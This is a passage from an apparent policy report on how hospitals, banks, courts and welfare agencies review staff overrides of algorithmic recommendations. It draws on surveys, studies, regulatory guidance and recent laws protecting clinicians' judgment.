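Testing might have been the right choice even at a low probability of sepsis, because a blood test does little harm and missing sepsis can be fatal. But she would have had the same incentive under the rules if the probability had been close to zero. Overriding the alert meant finding a doctor, persuading him and accepting the blame for a mistake, while complying only meant drawing blood, and nobody would have blamed her for a test that found nothing. When a nurse in her position complies with false alerts, the records don't show whether she disagreed with any of them.

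Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 that a computer had flagged a new patient for sepsis. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid straight away. Hart examined the patient and realised that he was on dialysis, so the fluid could be dangerous because his kidneys couldn't remove the excess. Hart objected, but the nurse in charge told him to follow the protocol. He refused. A doctor stepped in, and the patient received fluid slowly instead.

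This was very close to a broken-leg case, since a single fact that anyone could verify changed what the patient needed. But Hart's objection did not persuade his supervisor, and it succeeded only because a doctor happened to be there. Strictly speaking, he did not override the recommendation, because he lacked the authority to change the treatment. He could only refuse and hope that someone with authority agreed. An organisation that counts only formal overrides would miss such refusals, along with every case in which a nurse objected and then gave in.

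Both stories reached the public because the nurse turned out to be right. A nurse who wrongly dismissed an alert and delayed treatment for sepsis would be much less likely to tell a journalist. Such accounts can show that a rule stopped or nearly stopped a justified override, which is a good reason to examine the rule, but not whether nurses who resist alerts are usually right.

### Surveys by a nurses' union

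In 2023, National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, published a survey of 1,042 nurses. Twenty-four per cent said that a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's best interest. The union asked these nurses whether they could override the software.

| Answer | Share of the group | Approximate share of all respondents |
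|---|---|---|
| Allowed to override | 17% | 4% |
| Needed permission from a doctor or supervisor | 34% | 8% |
| Not allowed to override | 31% | 7% |

About two-thirds of the nurses who had disagreed with an algorithm said they could not override it on their own authority. But this group contained only about 250 people. The question also covered both staffing and patient care, and being unable to change the number of staff on a shift is very different from being unable to stop a treatment.

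The union surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to measure how much care each patient needed, a figure hospitals use to plan staffing. More than two-thirds of those nurses said the software's measurements did not match their own assessments. Sixty per cent of all respondents disagreed with a statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

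These percentages should not be read as national rates, because the respondents were not a random sample of American nurses, and those with complaints about the software were probably more likely to answer. The union also has an interest in the result. It campaigns for legal limits on such tools and negotiates over staffing, and employers can use lower software estimates of the care patients need to justify hiring fewer nurses. None of this means that the nurses' answers were untrue.

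The questions also have limits. A nurse can reliably report that she needed a doctor's permission, because she has direct experience of the rule. But her report that the software was wrong is an opinion about the patient, and nobody checked it against the patient's record or later condition. If her assessment differs from the software's, that shows only that at least one of them is mistaken.

Hospitals generally reply that the software supports their staff and does not replace their judgment. When union members protested against AI outside a Kaiser Permanente building in San Francisco in 2024, the hospital group said its AI tools did not make medical decisions and that clinicians remained at the centre of them. Both this and the nurses' complaint can be true, because a hospital may leave every final decision to a clinician and still require a nurse to follow the alert until she finds a doctor.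 A survey would be more informative than either side's general statements if it asked the same nurses what the written policy said, what they did after their last disagreement and what happened to them afterwards.

### Judges and journalists who disregard software

Some workplaces don't penalise people for ignoring the software. For a study published in 2023, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a tool meant to help with sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it useless, boring and a waste of time.

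Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool until it mainly advised judges when to order a presentence report with more information about an offender. Each county already had its own habits about when to order these reports. Where judges ordered one in nearly every serious case, following the advice meant doing what they already did. The commission had also explained the tool poorly, and some judges barely knew about it.

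Many of these judges never considered the tool's advice, so ignoring it is hardly evidence of independent thinking. The state paid to develop a tool that had little chance of improving decisions, but requiring judges to follow it would only have produced more paperwork. The interviews also can't show whether the judges would have sentenced better if they had considered the advice.

In a 2017 study, Angèle Christin compared American criminal courts, which had bought risk-assessment tools, with online newsrooms, which had software that showed in real time how many people were reading each article. Managers in both places spoke enthusiastically about data, but the people doing the work often found ways to limit its influence. Some ignored the numbers. Others criticised them openly, for instance by questioning the data or methods behind a score. Some manipulated the system, as when a court employee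 adjusted the information entered about a defendant until the score looked right.

Adjusting the inputs is the most troubling of these responses because it conceals the override. Suppose an officer thinks a defendant is low-risk, but the tool rates him high-risk. If she records a departure from the score, a reviewer can later check whether she was right. If she instead changes an answer about the defendant's job or housing to get the score she wants from the tool, she appears to have followed it. Anyone who uses the file to test or retrain the tool will also be using false data. An organisation that makes it too difficult or risky to override the tool openly may therefore lead staff to change the inputs more often.

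The newsrooms Christin studied also show how colleagues' opinions can reward independence. Traffic software only reports what readers click on, but an editor can easily treat it as advice about what to publish. Journalists who dismissed the numbers could present themselves as caring about quality, which matters to their professional standing. Colleagues' approval is a poor guide to whether an override is justified, since they may admire someone for resisting the software without knowing whether she was right.

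### Radiologists and child-welfare workers

Professional standing also protects radiologists, whose job is to form their own opinion of a scan. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed three groups of them at a large American hospital for a study published in 2022. One group looked for breast cancer, one for lung cancer, and one estimated children's bone age. All three used AI tools whose results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain.

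Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results. When the software's result differed from their own, they re-examined the image to try to work out what it might have detected, then compared that with what they knew. The other two groups did not do this consistently, and the AI had little influence on their final judgments. All three groups were free to override the AI, so permission alone did not produce careful overrides. The lung specialists' method also takes time, so a hospital that sets strict targets for scans read per hour could discourage it, even if the targets don't mention the AI.

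Lebovitz and colleagues studied how the radiologists worked and did not measure how often they were right. The lung specialists probably made better use of the software, but a group that ignored an inaccurate tool might have lost nothing. The three groups also read different kinds of image with different tools, so how they treated disagreement may have depended on the task.

Child-welfare workers have less protection. In a 2022 study, Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and interviewed them about how they used the county's risk tool. The workers had often resisted the tool's faulty scores.

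The workers often knew things about a family that the score left out, such as why a particular person had made the report. They also noticed that the tool predicted whether a child would be placed in care over the following two years, whereas they wanted to know whether the child was safe now. A child may be in no immediate danger but have a family history that raises the score, so a worker can decide against investigating without disputing the prediction. The county's records would not distinguish this kind of override, which serves an aim the tool was not designed for, from a disagreement about risk.

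Some workers nevertheless felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. By default, the county investigated cases with the highest scores, and a supervisor had to approve any exception. The workers had also received little explanation of how the tool calculated its scores, so they relied partly on one another to make sense of it. A worker might therefore follow a score she doubts because she can't tell whether she has spotted an error or doesn't understand the tool.

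These workers could feel the pressure they described without any formal punishment, and even if they misjudged what managers wanted. A worker who believes that her supervisor is counting disagreements may save them for cases where she feels most certain. An interview can reveal this belief, which no decision record contains. A researcher would also need to see how supervisors evaluate staff to find out whether the belief is correct, and to know what happened to the children to find out whether it makes decisions worse.

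## How organisations review overrides

Some institutions write down who may override the software, for what reasons and how often, so their staff don't have to guess whether a manager is counting their overrides. Bank regulators have published unusually detailed advice on this. Such documents show what an institution considers a good override, but not whether its managers follow the rules.

### Overrides in bank lending

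Many banks use a scorecard to decide who gets a credit card or a loan. It gives points for facts such as past repayments and current debts, and the bank normally refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. Approving someone below the cut-off is called a low-side override, and refusing someone above it is called a high-side override.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises America's national banks. Its *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) divides overrides into three groups by reason. Policy overrides apply a rule that management has made for certain applications. Informational overrides use facts that the scorecard leaves out, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides are based on "gut feeling".

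The OCC did not forbid intuitive overrides, but it wanted banks to record the reason for every override and track loan performance by reason, much as Meehl wanted to count how often clinicians' exceptions were right. A bank could then compare several hundred loans approved on hunches with several hundred approved because of large deposits.

Banks also control who may override. The OCC's 2021 handbook *Retail Lending* describes well-run banks as documenting who may approve exceptions. They typically limit the number or dollar value of exceptions each month, and most look more closely when the volume reaches a set threshold.

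A bank's override rate depends heavily on the denominator. In 1997, the OCC recommended dividing low-side overrides by the number of applicants below the cut-off, and high-side overrides by the number above it. In an example from the OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021), with an apparent cut-off of 650, the bank approved 72 of the 572 applicants below the cut-off, a low-side rate of 12.6 per cent. Dividing by all 1,732 applicants would have given only 4 per cent.

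The OCC left each bank to set its own maximum override rate. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline mentions a rumour that examiners became suspicious of rates above 10 per cent, but says the figure was not in their written procedures.

Some banks send borderline applicants, such as everyone who scores between 190 and 210, to an analyst and leave these decisions out of their override figures. The OCC objected and wanted banks to count approvals below 210 as overrides. Otherwise, the figures would omit the cases where staff used their judgment most.

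### Comparing overridden loans with the rest

The OCC's credit-card handbook suggests checking whether low-side overrides (approvals of applicants who scored below the cut-off) were worth making by comparing them with loans to people who only just passed. Officers choose the overrides individually, presumably because of some strength that the score misses, so those just below the cut-off should perform at least as well, but in the handbook's example they performed worse.

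| Score | Approved | Refused | Share of approved loans that went bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650–674 (just passed) | 400 | 50 | 5% |
| 625–649 | 60 | 350 | 8% |
| 600–624 | 10 | 100 | 11% |
| Below 600 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

These figures are weak evidence that the officers should stop making overrides. Eight per cent of 60 loans is only about five bad loans, compared with three at the 5 per cent rate. If the true risk were 5 per cent, luck alone would produce five or more bad loans nearly one time in five. Even if the difference is real, the officers may have chosen well from a weak group. If, say, 12 per cent of everyone who scored 625 to 649 would have defaulted, the officers showed some skill, but not enough to justify the loans at the same interest rate.

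The comparison is also slow, because borrowers may take 18 to 24 months to show whether they are creditworthy. And it can't work for high-side overrides, because of the selective labels problem. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another American bank supervisor, notes in a manual that lending to refused applicants just to improve a model would cost too much (FDIC 2024, whose text dates from 2007). Banks instead estimate how these applicants would have behaved. According to the OCC's retail handbook, smaller banks generally track only low-side overrides, so their override reports leave out good applicants whom an officer wrongly refused.

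Fair-lending checks cover some refusals that override a passing credit score. In 1997, the OCC told its examiners to look for applicants from a legally protected group whom a bank had refused despite a passing score, and to compare them with people outside the group who had similar scores and got loans. If the refused applicants were just as well qualified, the overrides may have been discriminatory. Examiners can make this comparison without knowing whether anyone would have repaid. But it tests whether officers treat similar people alike, so it would miss an officer who made equally bad refusals in every group.

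A high override rate may mean that staff override too freely or that the model is poor. The FDIC warns that frequent overrides amount to having no cut-off, though it allows for a temporary rise while staff get used to a new system. The OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve, in joint guidance on model risk, treated a high rate as a sign that the model might need rebuilding, especially if the overrides consistently improved its results. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right. If the overridden loans do well, the bank should look for information the officers have that the model lacks and consider adding it, but if the loans do badly, the bank has reason to limit overrides.

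The 2011 guidance also warned that people are less likely to question a model's result when it benefits them. A loan officer paid by volume may challenge many refusals but few approvals, so a bank can't assume that its staff have challenged every bad recommendation.

### The 2026 guidance and European rules

On 17 April 2026, American supervisors replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides, but it still advises banks to compare a model's output with what happened and to adjust models that stop performing well. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

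The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April, withdrew the regulator's 1997 and 2011 guidance. In June, the OCC combined earlier lending booklets into a new one, as its *Credit Risk* (2026) announced. The older documents are therefore best read as a record of how supervisors wanted banks to review overrides. The April guidance also excludes generative AI, so a bank that asks a language model to recommend loans has even less official advice on reviewing overrides of its recommendations. The agencies said that month that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of such systems.

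European rules are stricter for banks that use their own risk ratings to work out how much capital they must hold. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating and who approves the override. They must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, including a breakdown by the person responsible. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2008) similarly requires banks to name approvers and track overrides separately, but the excerpted rule does not require analysis by person.

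A loan officer may make only a few dozen overrides a year, so results for individual officers may be too imprecise to use, as they were for individual bail judges.

The European Banking Authority's guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), cover changes to both a model's inputs and its results. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* quotes their requirement that banks set criteria for both kinds of change. The guidelines also require banks to set a maximum override rate for each model. Staff may raise a borrower's estimated risk without limit, but banks must limit how far staff can lower it. This makes sense for setting capital requirements, where the main danger is underestimating losses, but in lending decisions the same rule would favour wrong refusals over wrong approvals.

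Including changes to the inputs closes a loophole. In a study first circulated in 2013, Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl examined a European bank that based its lending decisions on the scorecard and paid its loan officers by volume. Officers entered some applicants' details several times until the score passed the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. An ordinary override rate would not have counted this use of discretion.

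### Offender risk tools

Probation services use many of the same controls but permit different reasons for overrides. In American federal probation, policy allows officers to override the risk category for four groups: sex offenders, persistently violent offenders, people with severe mental illness and young offenders. Officers can also override for other reasons if they explain them and a supervisor approves. Unlike a bank's informational overrides, overrides for the four groups do not have to correct a forecast.

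In a 2006 practice guide on juvenile detention for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, an American charity, David Steinhart suggested keeping overrides to about 15 to 20 per cent. Some agencies also limit the size of an override, for instance by letting an officer move someone only one category up or down. This prevents the most extreme mistakes, but it also blocks large overrides in broken-leg cases, where one fact may justify moving someone from the highest category to the lowest.

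There seems to be no controlled test of whether such caps or approvals improve probation decisions. In some studies, officers' final categories predicted reoffending less well than the tool's original ones, which gives little reason to assume that a supervisor's approval prevents bad overrides. A supervisor may check only that the officer has given a permitted reason. She may also be more willing to approve a higher category than a lower one, since she would share the blame if someone moved to a lower category committed a serious crime.

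### Hospital committees that change the alerts

Hospitals often use override records to judge the software. A committee of doctors, nurses and pharmacists looks for alerts that staff nearly always dismiss and reads some of the cases. It may then switch an alert off, narrow the conditions that trigger it, or display it without interrupting the doctor.

In 2015, Allan Simpao and colleagues described such a review at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The committee switched off 63 drug-interaction rules, and the number of alerts shown to pharmacists fell by more than half. In 2022, Allison McCoy and colleagues reported that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who volunteered to review alerts had eliminated more than 70,000 unnecessary ones a week. Fewer interruptions save time and may restore attention to the remaining alerts, but they are not proof that doctors made better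 decisions.

A committee that looked only at the override rate could remove a useful alert. At the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, reviewers agreed with nearly all the allergy overrides but hardly any of the kidney-related ones. If clinicians often dismissed both kinds of alert, both might look like candidates for removal. A committee has to read charts to tell an irrelevant alert from one that clinicians are wrongly ignoring.

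### Trials of written reasons and blocked orders

The best evidence on these procedures comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned some of them. In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues studied 248 clinicians at 47 American practices. Software prompted some of them to justify prescribing an antibiotic for a respiratory infection and added their answer to the patient's record. If they wrote nothing, the software recorded there that they had given no justification.

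Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent among clinicians who had to give reasons, and from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in the control group. The requirement therefore accounted for about 7 percentage points of the fall in the first group. A year after the prompts stopped, that group's rate had risen to about 10 per cent, so clinicians had probably been responding to the prompt more than forming a lasting habit.

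This is good evidence for asking for written reasons when departures from the advice are usually wrong. The trial covered only illnesses for which antibiotics do not help, and it excluded patients with other conditions that might have justified prescribing them. It therefore can't show how many justified overrides the same request would deter in less clear-cut cases.

A stronger restriction caused harm in a trial that Brian Strom and colleagues reported in 2010. They tested a "nearly hard-stop" alert, which made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. As intended, clinicians gave up the order more often, after 57.2 per cent of these alerts compared with 13.5 per cent of cases in the control group. But the alert delayed necessary treatment for four patients, so the researchers ended the trial early.

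There seems to be no comparable trial of override caps, reason codes or sign-off levels in banks. Zalando selectively blocked price overrides, which is closer to a bank's problem, but this tested the value of the overrides rather than how rules affected the way managers made them.

### Just culture

Even with a well-designed procedure, managers must decide what to do when an override ends badly. One approach, from safety management, is "just culture", which aims to separate blameworthy conduct from honest mistakes so that people will report problems without fearing punishment for every accident. The psychologist James Reason popularised it in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*.

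David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, developed a version that many hospitals use. It divides unsafe conduct into three kinds and recommends a different response to each, whatever the outcome.

| Conduct | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip or mistake that the person did not intend | Console the person and fix the cause |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose danger the person does not see, or wrongly thinks justified | Coach the person and remove the incentive |
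| Reckless behaviour | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline the person |

Suppose a baker's score is below the cut-off, but a loan officer approves his loan because she has seen his signed contract to supply a supermarket. She records her reason and her manager signs off. The supermarket then goes bankrupt, and the baker defaults. If the risk was reasonable given what she knew, her decision belongs in none of the three categories, because she had a good reason and used authority the bank had given her. It would have been human error if she had misread the value of the contract. It would have been at-risk behaviour if she had routinely approved such loans without checking the contracts because she was busy. It would have been reckless if she had approved the loan knowing the contract was forged.

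Reason's version includes a "substitution test", which asks whether a similarly qualified colleague might have acted the same way in the same circumstances. To guard against outcome bias, a manager would tell colleagues what the officer knew but not how the decision turned out. The test can still make a justified override look like misconduct. If everyone else at the bank follows the scorecard to avoid blame, they may say that they would have refused the baker. The test also works badly for a nurse's impression of a patient, because she may be unable to convey it to the colleagues who judge her.

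The classification also depends on whether the organisation treats a recommendation as advice or as a rule. One of Reason's questions is whether the person knowingly broke a safe procedure, and a manager who regards the software's recommendation as the procedure will answer yes for every override. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote *Just Culture* (2007), argues that who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where they draw it. At naviHealth, for example, the company that set the length-of-stay target also decided whether a case manager had a good excuse for missing it.

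There is little evidence that just culture improves decisions. Dekker and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mersey Care, an English health trust, had fewer disciplinary cases and saved about £2.5 million after adopting a version focused on repairing harm. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether clinicians made better decisions. Organisations also usually apply just culture after an incident, so it gives managers no reason to examine a bad decision that happened to end well.

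### One loan officer under three rules

An organisation must therefore choose which decisions to examine, as well as how to judge them. Suppose the baker's loan officer handles 1,000 applications a year, and her bank wants to lend whenever the risk of default is below 15 per cent. The scorecard recommends approving 600 applicants and refusing 400. She overrides it 100 times, and 55 of those overrides are justified. She also follows 50 recommendations she had good reason to reject, so she makes 95 wrong decisions in all.

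Her bank could set an override-rate target, review only the loans that default, or review a random sample of 50 overrides and 50 decisions that followed the recommendation. The table shows how many wrong decisions each method would find on average if the reviewers knew everything she knew and judged perfectly. The target would find none because it only counts overrides.

| Wrong decision | Number made | Found by reviewing defaults | Found by random sample |
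|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, as recommended | 30 | 6 | About 2 |
| Refused, as recommended | 20 | 0 | About 1 |
| Approved, against the recommendation | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Refused, against the recommendation | 35 | 0 | 17 or 18 |
| Total | 95 | 9 | About 25 |

**An override-rate target.** If the bank tells her to halve her override rate to 5 per cent, she must give up 50 overrides. If she gives up all 45 bad ones and 5 good ones, her total errors fall from 95 to 55. If she gives up good and bad ones in proportion, they rise to 100. If she gives up 50 good ones because their reasons are hardest to document, they rise to 145. She meets the target in all three cases, so the bank can't tell from her override rate whether the target has helped. She might also override the recommendation for the baker if he applied in January but not if he applied in December, when she had used up her allowance.

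If the organisation reviews only bad outcomes, it will examine the 32 of her loans that default. Of these, 23 were sound decisions, including the baker's loan, but reviewers who know about the default may wrongly blame her for some of them. They will also miss the 31 unsound loans that borrowers happened to repay and all 55 wrong refusals. An officer who realised this could protect herself by refusing more people.

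**Review of a random sample.** Reviewers can judge each file without knowing the outcome, and the baker's loan is equally likely to be selected whether or not he repays. Of the three rules, only this one can find wrong refusals or show that the officer follows the scorecard when she shouldn't. It still misses most individual errors. If reviewers sample 50 of the decisions in which she followed the scorecard, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the sample will include none of her 50 mistaken ones, so the bank would learn more by pooling results from many officers. It should also weight the results, because each sampled override represents two overrides, while each sampled decision that followed the scorecard represents 18.

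In practice, reviewers would miss some errors even in the files they read. They see only what the officer recorded, so they may mistake a justified override for a bad one, or not notice that the officer ignored something an applicant said. Judging the application before seeing the scorecard's recommendation would help, since reviewers might otherwise examine overrides more critically than decisions that followed it.

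No published trial seems to compare these three rules. American radiologists have reviewed ordinary work through RADPEER, a programme in which they score colleagues' earlier readings of scans while interpreting new ones. Critics say reviewers report too few disagreements, partly because they are reluctant to mark down a colleague. A bank could reduce that problem by hiding the officer's name, but reviewers in a small branch might still recognise whose file it was.

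## Laws that protect or require human judgment

Organisations write most of their own rules on overrides, so they can change or ignore them. A law can limit that freedom by requiring an organisation to make overriding possible, by forbidding it to punish staff who override, or by changing who pays if a decision causes harm. A ban on retaliation or a change in liability can reduce the deviation penalty. Making overrides possible does not remove it, since a nurse may be allowed to dismiss an alert and still expect trouble for doing so.

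| Law or bill | Must overriding be possible? | Bans retaliation for overriding? | Changes liability? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No | Override duties apply from December 2027 |
| California's AB 1979 | Yes, in effect | No | No | In force from January 2027 |
| US Right to Override Act | Yes | Yes | No | Introduced in October 2025 |
| California's AB 2575 | Only as a statement of policy | Yes | Yes | Vetoed in September 2026 |

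### A duty to make overriding possible

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest general duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 14(4)(d), the provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the person overseeing it decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article contains no warning about overriding too often.

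Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

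A bank might give a loan officer a working override button but mark down her annual review each time she uses it. The software meets the provider's duty. It is debatable whether the bank meets its own duty, because an officer penalised for overriding has little "support", but the Act does not expressly forbid the practice. Its whistleblower provision does not cover her overrides, because it protects people who report breaches.

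These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

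A similar duty takes effect sooner in California, on 1 January 2027, under Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a law firm's summary, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI independently perform work that requires a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in that work. The medical boards can act against doctors who break the law, and licensing boards can seek a court order where a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

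The April version of the bill, described in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1979* (2026), was stricter. It required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output and that a professional used independent judgment when approving it. The final law protects the ability to use judgment, so a hospital might not break it even if a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report based on the San Jose *Mercury News*, says the state's medical association dropped its objections after the bill's author narrowed the wording. Spokespeople for the author and for the nurses' union that sponsored the bill could not name any current use of AI that the bill would prohibit.

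Several other states go further with insurers and forbid health plans to make clinical decisions by AI without a clinician's involvement, as National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* notes. Such a rule may do little to settle disputes like the one over naviHealth, because UnitedHealth already says that a physician makes every refusal.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a federal bill numbered S. 2997, on 9 October 2025. It would require any organisation using clinical AI to let health professionals override it whenever they judged at the time that an override was appropriate for the patient. This standard is close to the definition of a justified override but broader, because the professional's own judgment is enough, even if a better-informed colleague would have disagreed.

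The bill covers licensed, registered or certified health workers, including home health aides and doctors who only have admitting privileges at a hospital. It also covers insurers' employees who decide on coverage. Its definition of AI includes software that produces only a prediction, so a case manager like those at naviHealth could probably have used the bill if she had received a worse appraisal for extending stays beyond the predicted date. Punishment under the bill includes dismissal, a bad performance review, a worse schedule and a lost promotion.

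Proving the reason for a punishment is usually the hardest part of a worker's case. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker has to show that the override contributed to the punishment, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. The department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for repeated ones. Workers could also sue, with statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each unlawful punishment, and an employer could not force them into private arbitration.

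Another provision would prevent organisations from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional, or a small enough group, follows or rejects the software. Managers could still study how well the software performs. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a hospital's analyst could show a nurse's override rate to her supervisor. If not, the rule would make individual targets hard to use and stop a hospital from learning which clinicians override well. The European capital rule does roughly the opposite, requiring banks to analyse each responsible person's overrides.

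The limit on sharing has an exception for malpractice and negligence cases, and the bill explicitly gives no protection from such claims. A patient's lawyer might therefore be able to see a doctor's override record when her manager could not. For a doctor who mainly fears a lawsuit, the bill would remove only the penalty that worries her less.

Each organisation would also need a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, including representatives of any union. It would meet at least every three months to review how the organisation's AI policies were working and suggest improvements. Separately, the organisation would have to review staff feedback, including reports of outputs that need frequent overriding. This may be the bill's most practical provision, because hospitals that already review their alerts this way have removed many useless ones. It also doesn't require anyone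 to judge a colleague. The Senate sent the bill to its health committee on the day it was introduced. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have offered similar protection. As amended in June, it prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" her override of, or reliance on, the software's output. A worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, a state official who mostly handles disputes over pay and working conditions. Protecting reliance as well as overrides was sensible, because an employer that punished staff only for wrongly following the software would push them to override it too often.

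Assemblymember Liz Ortega, the bill's author, told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575*, that health workers were in a "double bind", blamed if they followed a wrong output and exposed to retaliation if they overrode it. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the nurses' union argued that nurses catch errors before they reach patients and that employers wanted them to keep quiet about the machines' mistakes. The main evidence for these claims is nurses' own testimony, which shows that such conflicts happen but not how often.

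Hospitals, insurers and the state medical association opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) claimed that the bill would give workers unrestrained authority to override software without review, and that a hospital could be liable for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. It also objected to the cost of requiring hospitals to disclose details of their software.

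Some of these objections fit earlier drafts better than the final bill. An April version would have required hospitals to tell staff that they were authorised to override, but the June amendments removed this requirement. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) lists no disclosure duties in its summary of the September version. Under the June text, workers still had to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could presumably have disciplined a nurse for poor care.

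The objection about discipline is stronger. Suppose a nurse overrides a sepsis alert and the patient deteriorates. The hospital disciplines her for missing the sepsis, and she replies that it has punished her for the override. Both are describing the same act, so somebody would have to decide whether a competent nurse could have dismissed that alert, which is a clinical question. The word "solely" could also have made the protection easy to avoid, since an employer might cite late paperwork as another reason. The federal bill's test is much more favourable to the worker.

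Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that he vetoed it because he found the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and invited legislators to try again. They could answer the second objection by having a clinical panel or licensing board advise the commissioner. The federal bill would face the same criticism because it gives retaliation complaints to the Labor Department.

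California law already forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care, which should cover a nurse who reports a faulty alert. It is less clear that the law covers a nurse who only dismisses the alert. From July 2027, another law, Senate Bill 947, will bar employers from disciplining or firing someone based on software output alone. According to Holland & Knight, a person must support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. A hospital manager could not fire a nurse solely because software ranked her poorly for rejecting its alerts, but could still count the ranking against her.

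### Who is liable afterwards

American malpractice law has no general rule that doctors must follow software or that they may ignore it. The patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances, and courts have traditionally looked to what doctors usually do. In 2019, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what these rules imply when an AI recommends a treatment and the patient is harmed.

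| AI recommended | Doctor | Why the patient came to harm | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Rejected it | The usual treatment would have worked | Yes |
| Usual treatment | Followed it | The usual treatment was wrong for this patient | No |
| Unusual treatment | Rejected it | The unusual treatment would have worked | No |
| Unusual treatment | Followed it | The unusual treatment was wrong | Yes |

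In every row, the doctor is safe if she gave the usual treatment and at risk if she didn't, whatever the software advised. Price and colleagues concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. It gives them little reason to accept unusual advice, even when it is better. Mock jurors gave doctors some credit for following the software, so they seem to consider its advice more relevant than this analysis implies.

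A clear broken-leg case should be safe to act on. Any competent doctor would have withheld the fluid from the Nevada dialysis patient, for example, so withholding it meets the standard of care. A doctor who departs from usual treatment because of an impression she can't explain is in a weaker position, even if her judgment is good. English law is a little more flexible. Since the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor has generally not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did, and since *Bolitho* in 1997 that opinion has also had to stand up to logical analysis.

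The standard can change as tools improve. If nearly all radiologists came to use a highly accurate program, ignoring its findings without checking them might become negligent. The law would then impose its own deviation penalty, which might be reasonable if it applied only to careless overrides. American courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so nobody knows how quickly this might happen.

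The liability part of AB 2575 would have prevented anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event, often someone else's act, that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

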